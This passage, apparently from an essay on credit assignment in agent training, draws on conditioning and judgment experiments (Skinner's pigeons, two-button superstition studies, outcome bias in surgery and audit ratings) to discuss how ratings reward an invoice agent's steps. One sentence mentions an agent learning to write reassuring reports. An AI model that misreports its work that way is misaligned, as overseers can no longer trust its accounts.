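Other behavior may not explain the whole gradient. The hyperactive rats in the 20-hole experiment had the steeper gradient, as expected if their extra activity filled the gap. But in the early sessions they averaged only 11 pokes a minute, about one every five seconds, and the effect of a reward on them faded within a second or so. Other behavior could explain the rest only if the rats poked in bursts or made movements that the equipment did not record. Johansen and colleagues considered whether hyperactivity caused the difference between the strains, and they cite other experiments,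 which varied the delay while keeping reward frequency roughly constant, as evidence that the hyperactive strain is also more sensitive to delay itself.

### Signals between the response and the reward

The click of a lever could act as a signal even in a delay the experimenter considers unsignaled. *Acquisition of a spatially defined operant with delayed reinforcement* (Critchfield and Lattal, 1993) avoided this by having rats break a light beam near the back wall of the chamber to get food 30 seconds later. The rats learned to do this without any signal, but they learned faster if a tone sounded when they broke the beam.

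A tone can help by becoming a conditioned reinforcer, a stimulus that is itself rewarding because food regularly follows it. It can also help by marking the response, making it stand out in memory so that the animal is more likely to recall it when the food arrives. The thesis *Human learning when reinforcement is delayed* distinguishes a conditioned reinforcer, which follows only correct responses, from a marking signal, which also follows errors.

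A marking signal helps an animal learn even though it gives no information about which response was right. *Marking in a visual operant discrimination in pigeons* (Edgar, 1984) describes earlier experiments in which rats chose between two locations and received a delayed reward for the correct choice. The rats learned better when a salient event followed every choice, whether right or wrong.

A signal during the delay can help or hinder learning, depending on when it appears. The 2009 review reports an experiment by B. Williams (not the author of the 1996 dissertation) in which food arrived 30 seconds after a rat pressed a lever. A five-second light helped the rats learn when it came on right after the press, but almost prevented learning when it came on in the last five seconds before the food. According to Johansen and colleagues, the later light absorbed the credit that would otherwise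 have strengthened the press.

Timing matters for people as well. In *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance*, an outcome followed a person's action after either 2 or 6 seconds, and a half-second signal began 1.5 seconds after the action. The signal therefore ended just as the outcome arrived with the 2-second delay, but 4 seconds before it with the 6-second delay. The delay determined whether the signal weakened or strengthened the person's performance.

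Signals also help maintain behavior that animals have already learned. Khaydarov and Lattal (2026), in *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement*, trained pairs of pigeons to peck within half a second of each other to earn grain for both birds. The delay before the grain then grew by a fraction of a second after each reward. When a signal accompanied the delay, the pairs generally kept coordinating better, and their performance was closer to what it was with immediate food.

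### Training a model on a stored log

A stored log preserves every step until the rating arrives, so a model trained on it doesn't depend on memory to span the delay. Step 6 of the invoice run is as complete in the file as step 40. Under the equal-credit rule, all 40 steps get −1.73 whether the user clicks thumbs down after ten seconds or after a week. A rat also keeps acting during the delay, so the food can reinforce unrelated actions, whereas the log ends at step 40 and contains no later actions for the rating to affect.

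A late rating can still cause other problems. The user may have forgotten the details of the run, and the developer may have released a new version of the model by then. If the user gave the agent two more tasks before rating the first, a developer who attaches a low rating to the whole session would also penalize the steps of those tasks.

The 34 steps after the misread dates are a closer match for the delay in the animal experiments, because they come between the mistake and the judgment. But a rat's gradient comes from how the rat learns, while a developer chooses the gradient in a training rule, either by giving every step equal credit, which produces no gradient, or by setting a discount factor. The values of λ in rats and the factor of 0.75 in pigeons therefore don't show how steep that gradient should be.

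Marking has no obvious counterpart in this kind of training, because it works on a memory that fades. Adding a beep to the log after every step would not change the credit of −1.73 that each step gets. The critic's running estimate of the score is the counterpart of a conditioned reinforcer. If the estimate drops at step 6, the misread dates have a consequence long before the user clicks. If it drops only at the final report, the report gets most of the blame, much as the light before the food took credit that should have gone to the lever press.

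Sutphin's second lever suggests a test for trained agents. Suppose a developer rewards runs in which the agent compares the total with the ledger. The agent may learn to make that comparison, or it may learn to run more checks of every kind, even useless ones. The final score would be the same either way, so the developer would need to count the useless checks separately. If their number had increased, a small penalty for each useless check might separate them from the useful one, as losing the water did for the rats at 16 and 32 seconds.

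## Conditioning experiments on superstitious behavior

Unlike in the experiments on delayed reward, the animal didn't have to do anything to get food in the best-known experiment on superstitious behavior. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner reduced pigeons to 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into place at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird was doing, and the bird could eat for five seconds.

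Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like a pendulum, and one made pecking movements toward the floor without touching it. None of these movements was noticeable before the regular feeding began.

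Skinner explained the behavior as a feedback loop. The bird tends to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food appeared. If the next food comes soon enough, the bird will probably be repeating the same movement, which strengthens the movement further. Longer intervals work less well because the bird does more varied things in between and repeats the movement more often without reward. Fifteen seconds was very effective and a minute much less so, although one established ritual survived an interval of two minutes.

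In one bird, a sharp turn of the head developed over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner withheld food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before nearly stopping. The hop returned when the food did. Skinner extinguished it again, but when feeding resumed this time, the bird started walking around the cage and never went back to hopping. One would expect this change if chance determines which movement the food strengthens.

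### Similar behavior in different birds

Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, notes that Skinner's short report leaves out how many sessions he ran, how he identified the rituals and how close in time each one was to the food. The timing matters most, because the food can strengthen only a movement that regularly comes just before it.

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, and recorded which of 16 kinds of behavior occurred in each second. Soon after eating, the birds circled, flapped their wings or moved along the wall, and these activities varied from bird to bird. Just before the food arrived, all four eventually came to peck at the wall that held the hopper. If accidental pairings with food had selected the behavior, the birds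 should have differed most at that moment.

The way the pecking developed is also hard to reconcile with Skinner's account. At first, three of the four birds usually had their heads in the hopper opening when food arrived. By his account, the food should have strengthened this behavior, but the birds abruptly stopped it and began to peck. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, without having pecked in any earlier session. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the passage of time had become a signal for food and that the birds responded to the signal as they would to food itself, an idea called stimulus substitution. They acknowledged that it didn't cover every case.

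Timberlake and Lucas, in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), used nine experiments to compare accidental reward, stimulus substitution and the possibility that frequent feeding brings out a species' natural ways of looking for food. Most of their pigeons circled away from the hopper after eating, then returned and stepped, bobbed and bumped along the hopper wall until more food came. Few pecked, which counts against stimulus substitution. Accidental reward did badly too:

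- The researchers trained two birds to peck the wall and two to turn in circles before the free food began, which gave these movements a head start. Both faded, and the usual behavior at the wall replaced them.
- They stopped the food for 12 sessions and then resumed it. The birds went back to their old behavior and did not take up a new one as Skinner's hopping bird had.
- They withheld food if a bird was close to the hopper while it waited. All four birds still began stepping and bobbing there, though three of them later did it less.

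When the researchers moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of the four birds mostly circled with their heads down, as pigeons do when they search the ground for food. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that Skinner's explanation of the rituals was wrong. They suspect that he focused on differences between the birds and treated movements such as circling, which mostly happens early in the interval, as equivalent to those that come right before the food.

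The evidence supports a weaker version of the idea that a reward can strengthen an action that did not produce it. Timberlake and Lucas found that rewards modified pigeons' behavior, but only within limits set by what the birds already tend to do around food. To test whether a reward can maintain a particular useless action, an experimenter has to choose the action in advance.

### Useless actions after a real reward

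In *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements*, Neuringer (1970) rewarded the first three key pecks of pigeons that had never been in an experiment, then delivered food at irregular times regardless of what they did. The birds kept pecking the key. Gleeson and colleagues obtained the same result in 1989.

Three rewards might therefore be enough to start a useless habit, but pecking is a poor behavior to test this with. In *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out that lighting a key before food arrives can make pigeons peck it, even if pecking is never rewarded. The pigeons keep pecking even when each peck cancels the food. In several other experiments that switched pigeons from earned to free food, pecking fell, often to almost nothing.

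People seem fairly resistant to forming superstitions when rewards arrive regardless of what they do. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a 1987 experiment by Ono in which 20 students could pull three levers while rewards arrived every 30 or 60 seconds, or at irregular times with those averages. Only three students developed persistent superstitions. People can also often tell when they are responsible for an event. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe asked participants whether their own response had caused a gain, a loss or no change in points, and participants were right in about 80% of trials. But they judged only one response at a time, and judging which of several actions earned a reward is harder.

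### A useless button and a paying button

Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, gave students two buttons, only one of which ever produced rewards. A reward became available at irregular times, every 30 seconds on average, and the student's next press of that button delivered it. Most students also pressed the other button, which did nothing. Catania and Cutts attribute this to timing, since presses on the useless button were often followed by a rewarded press on the working one.

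According to *Intermittent consequences and problem solving* (Heltzer and Vyse, 1994), most of the students also offered the theory that the button that gave rewards worked only after a certain number of presses on the other one.

The reward schedule makes this an easy mistake. Suppose a reward is equally likely to become available at any moment. A student who presses the working button once a second has about a 3% chance of a reward each time, because only a second has passed since the last press. If the student spends five seconds on the useless button and then returns, the chance is about 15%. The student is right that the working button is more likely to give a reward after a spell on the useless one, but waiting five seconds without pressing anything would have the same effect.

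Waiting doesn't help if every press has the same chance of producing a reward. Polson (1991), in *Developing and Maintaining Precurrent Behavior*, describes an experiment by Taylor in which each press on the working key had a 4% chance of a reward. Four of five students almost stopped using the useless key after about two sessions, while the fifth pressed it at a very high rate in all six. Polson's own participants, who had a 2% chance per press, generally stopped quickly as well. This fits the explanation that the students with the 30-second schedule were misled by how often rewards followed useless presses. But students also miss more rewards by pressing the useless key when every press on the working key has the same chance, because they could have used that time to press the working key. With the 30-second schedule, they lose little because the reward stays available until they collect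 it.

Catania and Cutts then added a changeover delay. After a press on the useless button, presses on the rewarded button earned nothing until a set time had passed. This reduced or ended the useless pressing, and Heltzer and Vyse report that the false belief disappeared too. The simplest interpretation is that the useless presses had depended on being close in time to the reward. But the delay also penalized each useless press by postponing the next reward. Sutphin's rats, which told two levers apart at 16 and 32 seconds only if the wrong lever canceled their water, suggest that such a penalty can matter a great deal. Some students who had the delay from the beginning still developed complex superstitions.

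Ingvarsson and Fernandez object to calling the presses superstitious because the label assumes that the rewards strengthened them, when something else about the situation might have prompted them. They accept that rewarding one action may sustain a similar action that earns nothing.

A delay can eliminate useful behavior too. In another of Polson's conditions, pressing the second button raised the chance of a reward on the first from 2% to 8% for 15 seconds. He later added a brief delay between this press and the better odds. Two of the four people he tested almost stopped pressing the second button, although it still helped them. So a behavior that disappears when a delay separates it from the reward was not necessarily useless.

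### The parallel with a useless step in a run

The two-button experiment resembles agent training more closely than Skinner's does. Nothing Skinner's pigeons did affected the food, whereas an agent's run usually contains steps that really do earn the reward. Suppose that the invoice agent has a habit of listing the folder's contents a second time and then comparing its total with the ledger. Only the comparison helps, so the success rates might look like this:

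| Second folder listing | Ledger comparison | Correct totals |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80% |
| no | yes | 80% |
| yes | no | 40% |
| no | no | 40% |

If the agent nearly always does both steps or neither, a developer will see an 80% success rate with the listing and 40% without it. A rule that gives every step equal credit will make both steps more common. More runs of the same kind won't correct this, because the listing's association with success isn't due to chance. A developer can learn that the listing contributes nothing only from runs with one step but not the other, and the agent stops producing those once it does both every time.

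Useless presses also cost the students little, just as an extra listing costs the agent nothing if the developer scores only the total.

The changeover delay doesn't transfer as well. It works on people because closeness in time matters to them. Adding ten harmless steps between the listing and the comparison would cut the listing's credit by about 40% under a rule that keeps 95% of the credit per step, but wouldn't change it under an equal-credit rule.

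Separating the two actions in the data should work under either rule. *Concurrent performances* reports an experiment that alternated periods when responses on both of two keys were rewarded with periods when responses on only one were. When one key stopped producing rewards altogether, responding on it fell more while the other key was producing them than while it was not. So rewards on one key were not sustaining responses on the other, apparently because of the alternation. A developer could similarly block the second listing in a random half of training runs and make sure the agent compares the ledger in all of them.

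### A test for superstitious steps

A trained agent's step is superstitious if the agent repeats it across runs, removing it doesn't change the result, and the agent learned it because it came before a reward. Without the last condition, the term would cover every useless habit, including habits a language model picked up from human writing before anyone rewarded it for finishing tasks. Those inherited habits would correspond to the pigeons' foraging movements.

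To test whether a step matters, a developer can stop a run just before the step and make two copies. The agent takes the step in one copy, and the developer blocks it in the other. The agent finishes both, and the developer compares the results over many runs. Deleting the second listing from a finished log would not show whether the step mattered, because the log already contains the total that the agent worked out after seeing the listing.

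Some steps that look useless serve a purpose. Polson recounts an experiment in which a rat got food only for lever presses at least 48 seconds apart. In one session, the rat nibbled a piece of wood while it waited, and 34 of its 82 presses earned food. In a later session without wood, only 3 of 171 did. The nibbling kept the rat from pressing too soon, though it had no effect on the feeder.

Polson also describes four high school boys who, to earn a reward, had to wait between 8.2 and 10.25 seconds before pressing a key again. They filled the time by pressing three other keys, which had no effect, in fixed patterns. All four said the patterns earned the rewards, and none mentioned time. They misunderstood why the patterns worked, but without the patterns they might well have pressed too early.

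An agent's second folder listing could help in the same way, by giving a slow upload time to finish. The developer can test this by replacing the listing with a pause of equal length. If the success rate stays the same with the pause but drops when both are removed, the agent needs the time rather than the listing.

Blocking a step can also disrupt the steps that normally follow it. An agent that always lists the folder before it compares the ledger may skip the comparison when it can't list the folder. The success rate would then fall even though the listing contributes nothing. The developer can avoid this by requiring the comparison in both copies.

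A habit may start by accident and become useful later. In a 1959 experiment by Blough, pigeons saw one of two signals and had to choose the matching one after a delay. Some birds developed a different ritual for each signal. Blough proposed that accidental rewards had started the rituals, which then began to guide the birds' choices. At that point, he wrote, the rituals were no longer superstitious because they brought the birds more food. A trained agent might likewise come to use an initially pointless file listing as a reminder of the file names.

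The number of runs limits what the test can detect. If about 75% of runs succeed, comparing 100 runs with the step to 100 without it gives a difference in success rates with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points at the usual 95% level. The margin falls to 6 points with 400 runs of each and to 2 points with about 3,600 of each. A finding of "no effect" therefore means that any effect is smaller than the margin.

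Asking the agent why it takes a step is no substitute. Heltzer and Vyse had 24 students use two keys to move a circle through a grid and work out how to earn points. Any route to the opposite corner could earn a point. When successful routes earned points at random, six of eight students wrote down false rules, for example that the circle had to pass through particular squares. Only two of eight did so when every second successful route earned a point, and one of eight when every successful route did. The two students in the random group who avoided false rules repeated a single route most often, which let them see that the same route earned a point only some of the time.

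The developer can also test whether reward taught the model to take the step, starting by counting how often the model takes it before and after training. If the step was already common before training, reward may have had little effect. If it became more common, the developer can repeat the training from the same starting model and block the step in a random half of the runs, so that it no longer correlates with success. If the habit came from the association with reward, it should then grow less than it did in the original training.

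One could look for superstitions of the kind Skinner described by training several copies of a model with the scores shuffled among the runs, so that no action affects the reward. If the copies pick up different useless habits, those habits were probably reinforced by chance. If they all pick up the same one, it more likely comes from the model they started with, much as the similar behavior of different pigeons suggested that it came from their natural feeding behavior.

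Two results from agent training come close to meeting the criterion. Yang and colleagues' agent searched the web needlessly when it saw an irrelevant tag. But their comparison varies both the tag and the search, so it isn't a removal test, and searching was a useful step that the agent applied too widely. Iskander and colleagues warned that the agents in their sports game were prone to superstition, but did not identify a useless action the agents had learned. These results are weak evidence that training on outcomes teaches agents superstitious steps, though the two-button experiment is a good reason to test for them.

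## Experiments on how knowing the outcome changes blame

Knowing how an agent's work turned out can change a rater's opinion of it. Psychologists test for this effect by writing one account of a decision, giving it two different endings, and asking people to judge the decision. Everything before the ending is identical, so if one version gets higher ratings on average, the ending is the likely reason.

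### Two biases in the invoice run

Outcome bias means judging the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. Hindsight bias means overestimating how predictable a result was after learning it.

Suppose that at step 6 of the invoice run, all the agent knew about the date format was that 90% of the company's suppliers write the month first. Reading 05/03 as 3 May was the better guess, although it was wrong this time. A rater who sees the wrong total and says anybody could have known the dates were day-first is showing hindsight bias. A rater who accepts the 90% figure but still gives step 6 a lower mark than if the total had been right is showing outcome bias. Pointing out the 90% figure might correct hindsight bias, but outcome bias can persist even when a rater knows the odds.

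### A heart operation with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, separated the two biases by telling people the odds. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in the other.

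Twenty students rated 15 medical decisions, including one to operate on a patient, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They were told to judge the quality of the thinking. The decision to operate received an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, students rated the decision higher after a success 44% of the time and higher after a failure 9% of the time. Otherwise they gave both cases the same rating, often because they remembered their earlier answer. The design therefore probably understates the effect.

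The researchers asked the last eight students whether the outcome should have influenced their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed the outcome hadn't influenced them, yet they rated successes 0.29 to 1.43 points higher than failures.

Medical cases leave room for doubt about what the physician knew, so another experiment used gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and participants rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. Ratings of choosing the gamble averaged 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Ratings of taking the $200 also depended on the gamble's result, averaging 15.1 if it would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

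In one experiment, students read about a classmate who twice picked a deck of cards and drew a card from it, with a red card winning $20 for each of them. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the unknown deck has fewer red ones. But when the classmate lost both times, 12 of 29 students became less willing to let this person decide for them and 3 became more willing. When the classmate won both times, 13 of 29 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

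Baron and Hershey thought that knowing the outcome might draw attention to certain arguments. For example, a death during surgery might make the 8% risk stand out. Their evidence was mixed, since participants gave more weight to arguments that fit the outcome when a physician decided on surgery, but not when the patient did.

### The 2023 replication

Twenty students are too few for a good estimate of the effect's size. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation experiment online with 692 people. Each person read only one version, chosen at random, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed.

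| Who decided | Experiment | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Physician | 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Patient | 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Researchers compare effects across experiments using d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. In the replication, d was 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. If ratings followed a bell curve, a d of 1.10 would put the average rating after a success above 86% of the ratings after a failure.

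Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 people said it probably or definitely should not. They still rated the decision 1.71 on average after a success and 0.96 after a failure (d = 0.64). With so few people, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. So objecting to outcome bias doesn't prevent it, but we can't tell from this experiment whether objecting reduces the bias.

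Nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so the experiment can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. Participants also had to state whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision, which may have made the outcome more prominent. Some gave ethical reasons for their rating, mostly that the physician should have left the choice to the patient. In the physician's case, 29 people gave such reasons after a failure and 16 after a success, although the objection applies equally to both. The failure may have prompted people to look for a fault in how the decision was made.

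### How predictable the result seems

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. As Baron and Hershey describe them, he gave people accounts of a situation and asked how probable various outcomes were. He told some people what had happened and asked them to estimate what they, or others, would have said without knowing. Their estimates for that outcome were higher than those of people who hadn't been told. Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism", which AHRQ PSNet (2005), a US patient safety site, explains as a tendency to see reported outcomes as having been relatively inevitable.

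Fischhoff also asked people how relevant each item in the account was to their judgment, and the answers depended on which outcome they had been given. Similarly, a rater reading the log of a long run may consider the date format the most important detail if they know the total is wrong, but might skip over it if the total were right.

The Kellogg School (2012) describes a review by Roese and Vohs that distinguishes three levels of hindsight bias, from basic memory processes up to inference and belief. Bias at one level doesn't always come with bias at the others. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their earlier expectations as about 7 points closer to the actual outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it happened. A rater could likewise misremember what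 they expected of an agent and still be surprised by the result.

### Doctors and hospital incidents

Knowing the outcome also affects experts' judgments. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave 62 doctors who supervise trainees six cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. In one case, a trainee treated a patient's shortness of breath as pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovered on antibiotics or turned out to have the clot and got worse. The supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones. The lowest passing grade in the Netherlands, where the study took place, is 6.

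When the supervisors explained their scores, about 97% of their comments concerned the diagnostic process rather than the outcome. But they made more negative comments after a bad outcome, 2.35 per case compared with 1.80. Van Sassen and colleagues also cite a study by Zwaan in which physicians found twice as many errors in an ambiguous case when the diagnosis proved wrong, although the reasoning was identical. If a developer asks raters for reasons, the raters may therefore criticize particular steps that they would not have criticized if the run had succeeded.

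The higher score may be the unfair one. The trainee overlooked the other diagnosis in both versions, and a good ending may have made supervisors too lenient. Similarly, if the missing March invoice and the extra April one were for the same amount, the total would be right and the rater might praise a run with a serious mistake in it.

Severity also affects blame. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, asked 212 people about three hospital incidents that ended in little or no harm, severe harm or death. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 with little or no harm to 3.25 with a death, while ratings of how avoidable the incident was stayed at about 4. This looks like outcome bias without hindsight bias, although the avoidability ratings were already high and had less room to rise.

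In nearly all these experiments, the researcher picks one decision for people to judge. The results show that a bad ending increases blame for that decision, but not which of 40 steps people would blame if they had to choose. Fischhoff's relevance ratings and Zwaan's error counts come closer to showing this. A direct test would give raters two versions of the invoice log that differ only in the amounts on the two misfiled invoices, so that the errors cancel out in one version and produce a wrong total in the other. If raters named different steps as the worst in the two versions, the outcome would be affecting which step they blame as well as how much they blame it.

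### Audit checks that find nothing

Auditors check a company's accounts for misstatements, and a careful auditor investigates figures that look odd. Most of these figures turn out to have an innocent explanation. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer) cites a study of 160 audit samples in which nearly 60% contained no misstatement. Investigating them still takes time, and supervisors evaluate auditors partly on whether they stay within a time budget.

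*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) tested how supervisors evaluate an auditor's checks for misstatements. Two of the researchers, Schaefer and Brazel, summarize the results in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*. Supervisors rewarded an auditor whose check found a misstatement, but gave a significantly lower evaluation when the same kind of check found an innocent explanation. The difference remained even when supervisors had approved the check beforehand. According to Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, documenting the reason for a check's extra hours didn't earn the auditor a reward either.

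They tried rewarding fruitless checks. In their experiment, 112 auditors read that they had done a sensible check that found nothing. Half received a good evaluation for it and half a middling one. All then reviewed sales figures that contained a warning sign. Those with the good evaluation saw it as a lucky break unlikely to happen again, which made them less inclined to investigate further. They recognized more serious warning signs but did not act on them more often, and they were less willing to tell their manager. Auditors whose real supervisors had regularly rewarded such checks were more motivated to investigate. The published version reports across three experiments that rewards can backfire (abstract reprinted by NC State, 2021).

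A training rule wouldn't produce this particular backlash, because it makes a rewarded step more likely whether or not the agent expects another reward. But the lower ratings for fruitless checks could still matter. Suppose an agent compares its total with the ledger before reporting. In 90% of tasks the total is already right and users rate the run 0.8 out of 1, minus a small deduction if the comparison kept them waiting. In the other 10%, the comparison catches an error and raises the rating from 0.2 to 0.8. The average benefit of the comparison is

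0.1 × 0.6 − 0.9 × deduction

With a deduction of 0.05, the comparison gains 0.015 on average and becomes more common. With a deduction of 0.10, it loses 0.03 on average and training gradually removes it. Removing it would be right if the delay were really that bad for users, but a mistake if they resented the delay only because the comparison found nothing, or if a wrong total did more damage than their ratings reflect.

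There may be no such deduction. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues ran two experiments with practicing auditors that separated the decision to investigate, its result and the extra time. Supervisors rewarded auditors who found a misstatement but did not penalize those who found none, even if they went over budget. If users behave this way, the deduction is zero and the ledger comparison will become more common.

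Raters can even favor a check that can't help. In another of Baron and Hershey's cases, a woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and her physician would treat her immediately only if the chance was at least 20%. A positive result on the available test would have raised the chance to just 17%, so the test couldn't affect her treatment. Students still rated ordering the test positively and skipping it negatively, whether or not she had cancer. They didn't have to pay for the test or wait for it, which may be why they were more generous than the audit supervisors in the 2016 study. A user waiting for an agent to finish is probably more like the supervisors.

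### When the outcome is evidence

Baron and Hershey argue that using the outcome to judge a decision is an error only if the judge has all the relevant information the decision maker had. If the decision maker knew things the judge doesn't, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision. Suppose careful agents get the invoice total wrong in 10% of runs and careless agents in 50%, and a user considers both kinds equally likely. After a wrong total, the probability that the agent was careless is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If the user has read the log and knows the agent was careful, the wrong total should not change their judgment of the agent.

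There are also practical reasons to judge by results. Evaluators often struggle to establish what a decision maker knew, and the decision maker may try to mislead them. Judging by results also helps with an agent that has learned to write reassuring reports, because a wrong total is harder to explain away than a vague account of the work.

Another argument for using outcomes in training is that a developer can average ratings over many runs. Suppose raters always give a decision to operate 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, as in the replication. An operation with an 8% death rate would average 1.70, and one with a 20% death rate would average 1.54. The average favors the safer operation even if no rater considered the odds. Here, outcome bias mostly adds random error, which shrinks with more runs. But this works only if raters see successes and failures in their true proportions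 and their ratings reflect how bad each result is.

A user who has read only the final report of a long run knows very little about what the agent saw. If the total is wrong, that user can reasonably give the run as a whole a thumbs down. An accountant with the full log is more like the participants who knew the odds. If the log shows that month-first dates were the better guess, marking down step 6 because the total was wrong is outcome bias. If the agent had already opened an invoice dated 25/03, which can only be day-first, the misreading was careless whether or not the total came out right.

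Most raters are somewhere in between, because they have the log but don't read all of it. They know from the wrong total that there is an error to look for. Once they find it, they should judge the step by what the agent could have known at that point, including anything it could easily have checked.

Finding the decisive step is a different task. A rater has to use the result, because the question is whether fixing step 6 would have made the total correct. But a decisive step isn't necessarily a bad decision. If 90% of suppliers write the month first, penalizing the agent for guessing month-first pushes it toward reading dates day-first, which would be wrong for most suppliers.

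### Remedies

Reflection doesn't seem to be enough to remove the effect of knowing the outcome. The supervisors in van Sassen and colleagues' experiment scored each case again after writing down what the trainee had done well and badly, and the scores did not change significantly. Expertise may reduce the effect somewhat. Lea and colleagues found a weaker effect among people with expertise in patient safety, but 24% of these experts still chose a punitive recommendation after a death, compared with 15% after little or no harm.

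A specific instruction to judge as if they didn't know the outcome worked better at reducing people's hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome put its probability at 58.85% on average, which fell to 49.22% when they were then given this instruction. The reduction was about as large as the hindsight bias usually found in such experiments. However, the participants were estimating probability, not blame, so the instruction might not help a rater who estimates the odds correctly but still marks the step down because of the outcome.

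Aiyer and colleagues cite two studies that did reduce outcome bias, but don't say by how much. Sezer and colleagues drew people's attention to the decision makers' intentions before they evaluated the decisions, and Savani and King encouraged people to see outcomes as the product of external forces. A developer could similarly show raters the agent's reasoning at step 6 before asking them to judge that step.

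Hiding the outcome until the rater has judged the decision should remove its influence. None of the medical or audit experiments above tested this, because all the participants knew the outcome when they gave their ratings. The closest evidence comes from mock juries. NYU's *Fighting Hindsight Bias in White-Collar Investigations* reports that people who know the outcome consistently consider it more likely, and the defendant more culpable, than people who don't, though it gives no effect sizes.

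Hiding only an agent's final report may not hide the outcome from raters, because earlier steps can reveal how the task is going. The developer could show raters the log one step at a time and ask for a label before revealing the next step. But raters might then miss the misread dates, since 3 May looks like an ordinary date until they see that the total is wrong.

A developer could get around this by collecting step labels both before and after revealing the total. Some steps that raters mark down only after seeing the total will be real errors that it helped them find, and others will be reasonable choices that turned out badly. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need to check what information the agent had at each step, such as whether it had already opened the invoice dated 25/03.

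## Experiments on order and salience in judging sequences

Two people who both know that the invoice total is wrong can still disagree about which step to blame. Psychologists have studied how such judgments depend on the order of events and on how much attention each event draws. In some experiments, people judge which event caused an outcome, and in others they rate a whole sequence, such as a vacation or a conversation. A user who gives a thumbs down may be blaming one step or rating the whole experience.

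### Earlier and later causes

People tend to say that the last basket won a basketball game, even if the first was worth as many points. Henne, Kulesza and colleagues studied this preference in five experiments with 5,507 people in 2021. Participants generally considered the later of two events to be more of a cause, which is a recency effect. But when either event alone would have been enough to produce the outcome, they favored the earlier one.

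The researchers explain both results by proposing that people decide whether an event caused an outcome by imagining that the event had not happened and asking whether the outcome would still have occurred. People do this more readily for recent events than for earlier ones.

Quillien, O’Neill and Henne, in *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, use a mathematical model of this process. The model generates many imagined versions of what happened. An event counts as a cause to the extent that its presence correlates with the outcome across those versions. Suppose the earlier event still happens in 90% of the imagined versions, but the later one in only 50%. The correlations with the outcome are then:

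| | Earlier event | Later event |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome needs both events | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Either event is enough | 0.69 | 0.23 |

The earlier event nearly always happens. If the outcome needs both events, it therefore depends mostly on the later one. If either event is enough, the earlier one usually produces the outcome alone, so the later one seldom matters.

In the invoice run, the total was wrong only because the agent both misread the dates at step 6 and skipped the ledger comparison at step 37, so this account predicts that people will tend to blame step 37. If the agent had also entered one invoice twice at step 30, either the misreading or the double entry would have made the total wrong. The account predicts that people would then blame the misreading more than the double entry. Neither would be a decisive step, because the total would still be wrong if only one were corrected.

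In the 2021 experiments, asking participants to picture the earlier event going differently weakened the pattern, and asking them to do the same for the later event strengthened it. A labeling form that asks "What if the agent had read the dates correctly?" could therefore change which step a rater blames, even if the question gives the rater no new information.

Praise seems to favor late events too. Ziano and Pandelaere's *Late-Action Effect* reports ten experiments with 5,307 people, in settings from sports to business, in which people judged that actions closer to a final good outcome contributed more to it. They found it easier to imagine things going wrong at that point, and they saw less time left for the result to change. The effect was weaker when an action didn't change the provisional result, such as the current score. A successful invoice run has no visible score, so the effect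 might be weaker there too.

### A dispute about a conveyor belt

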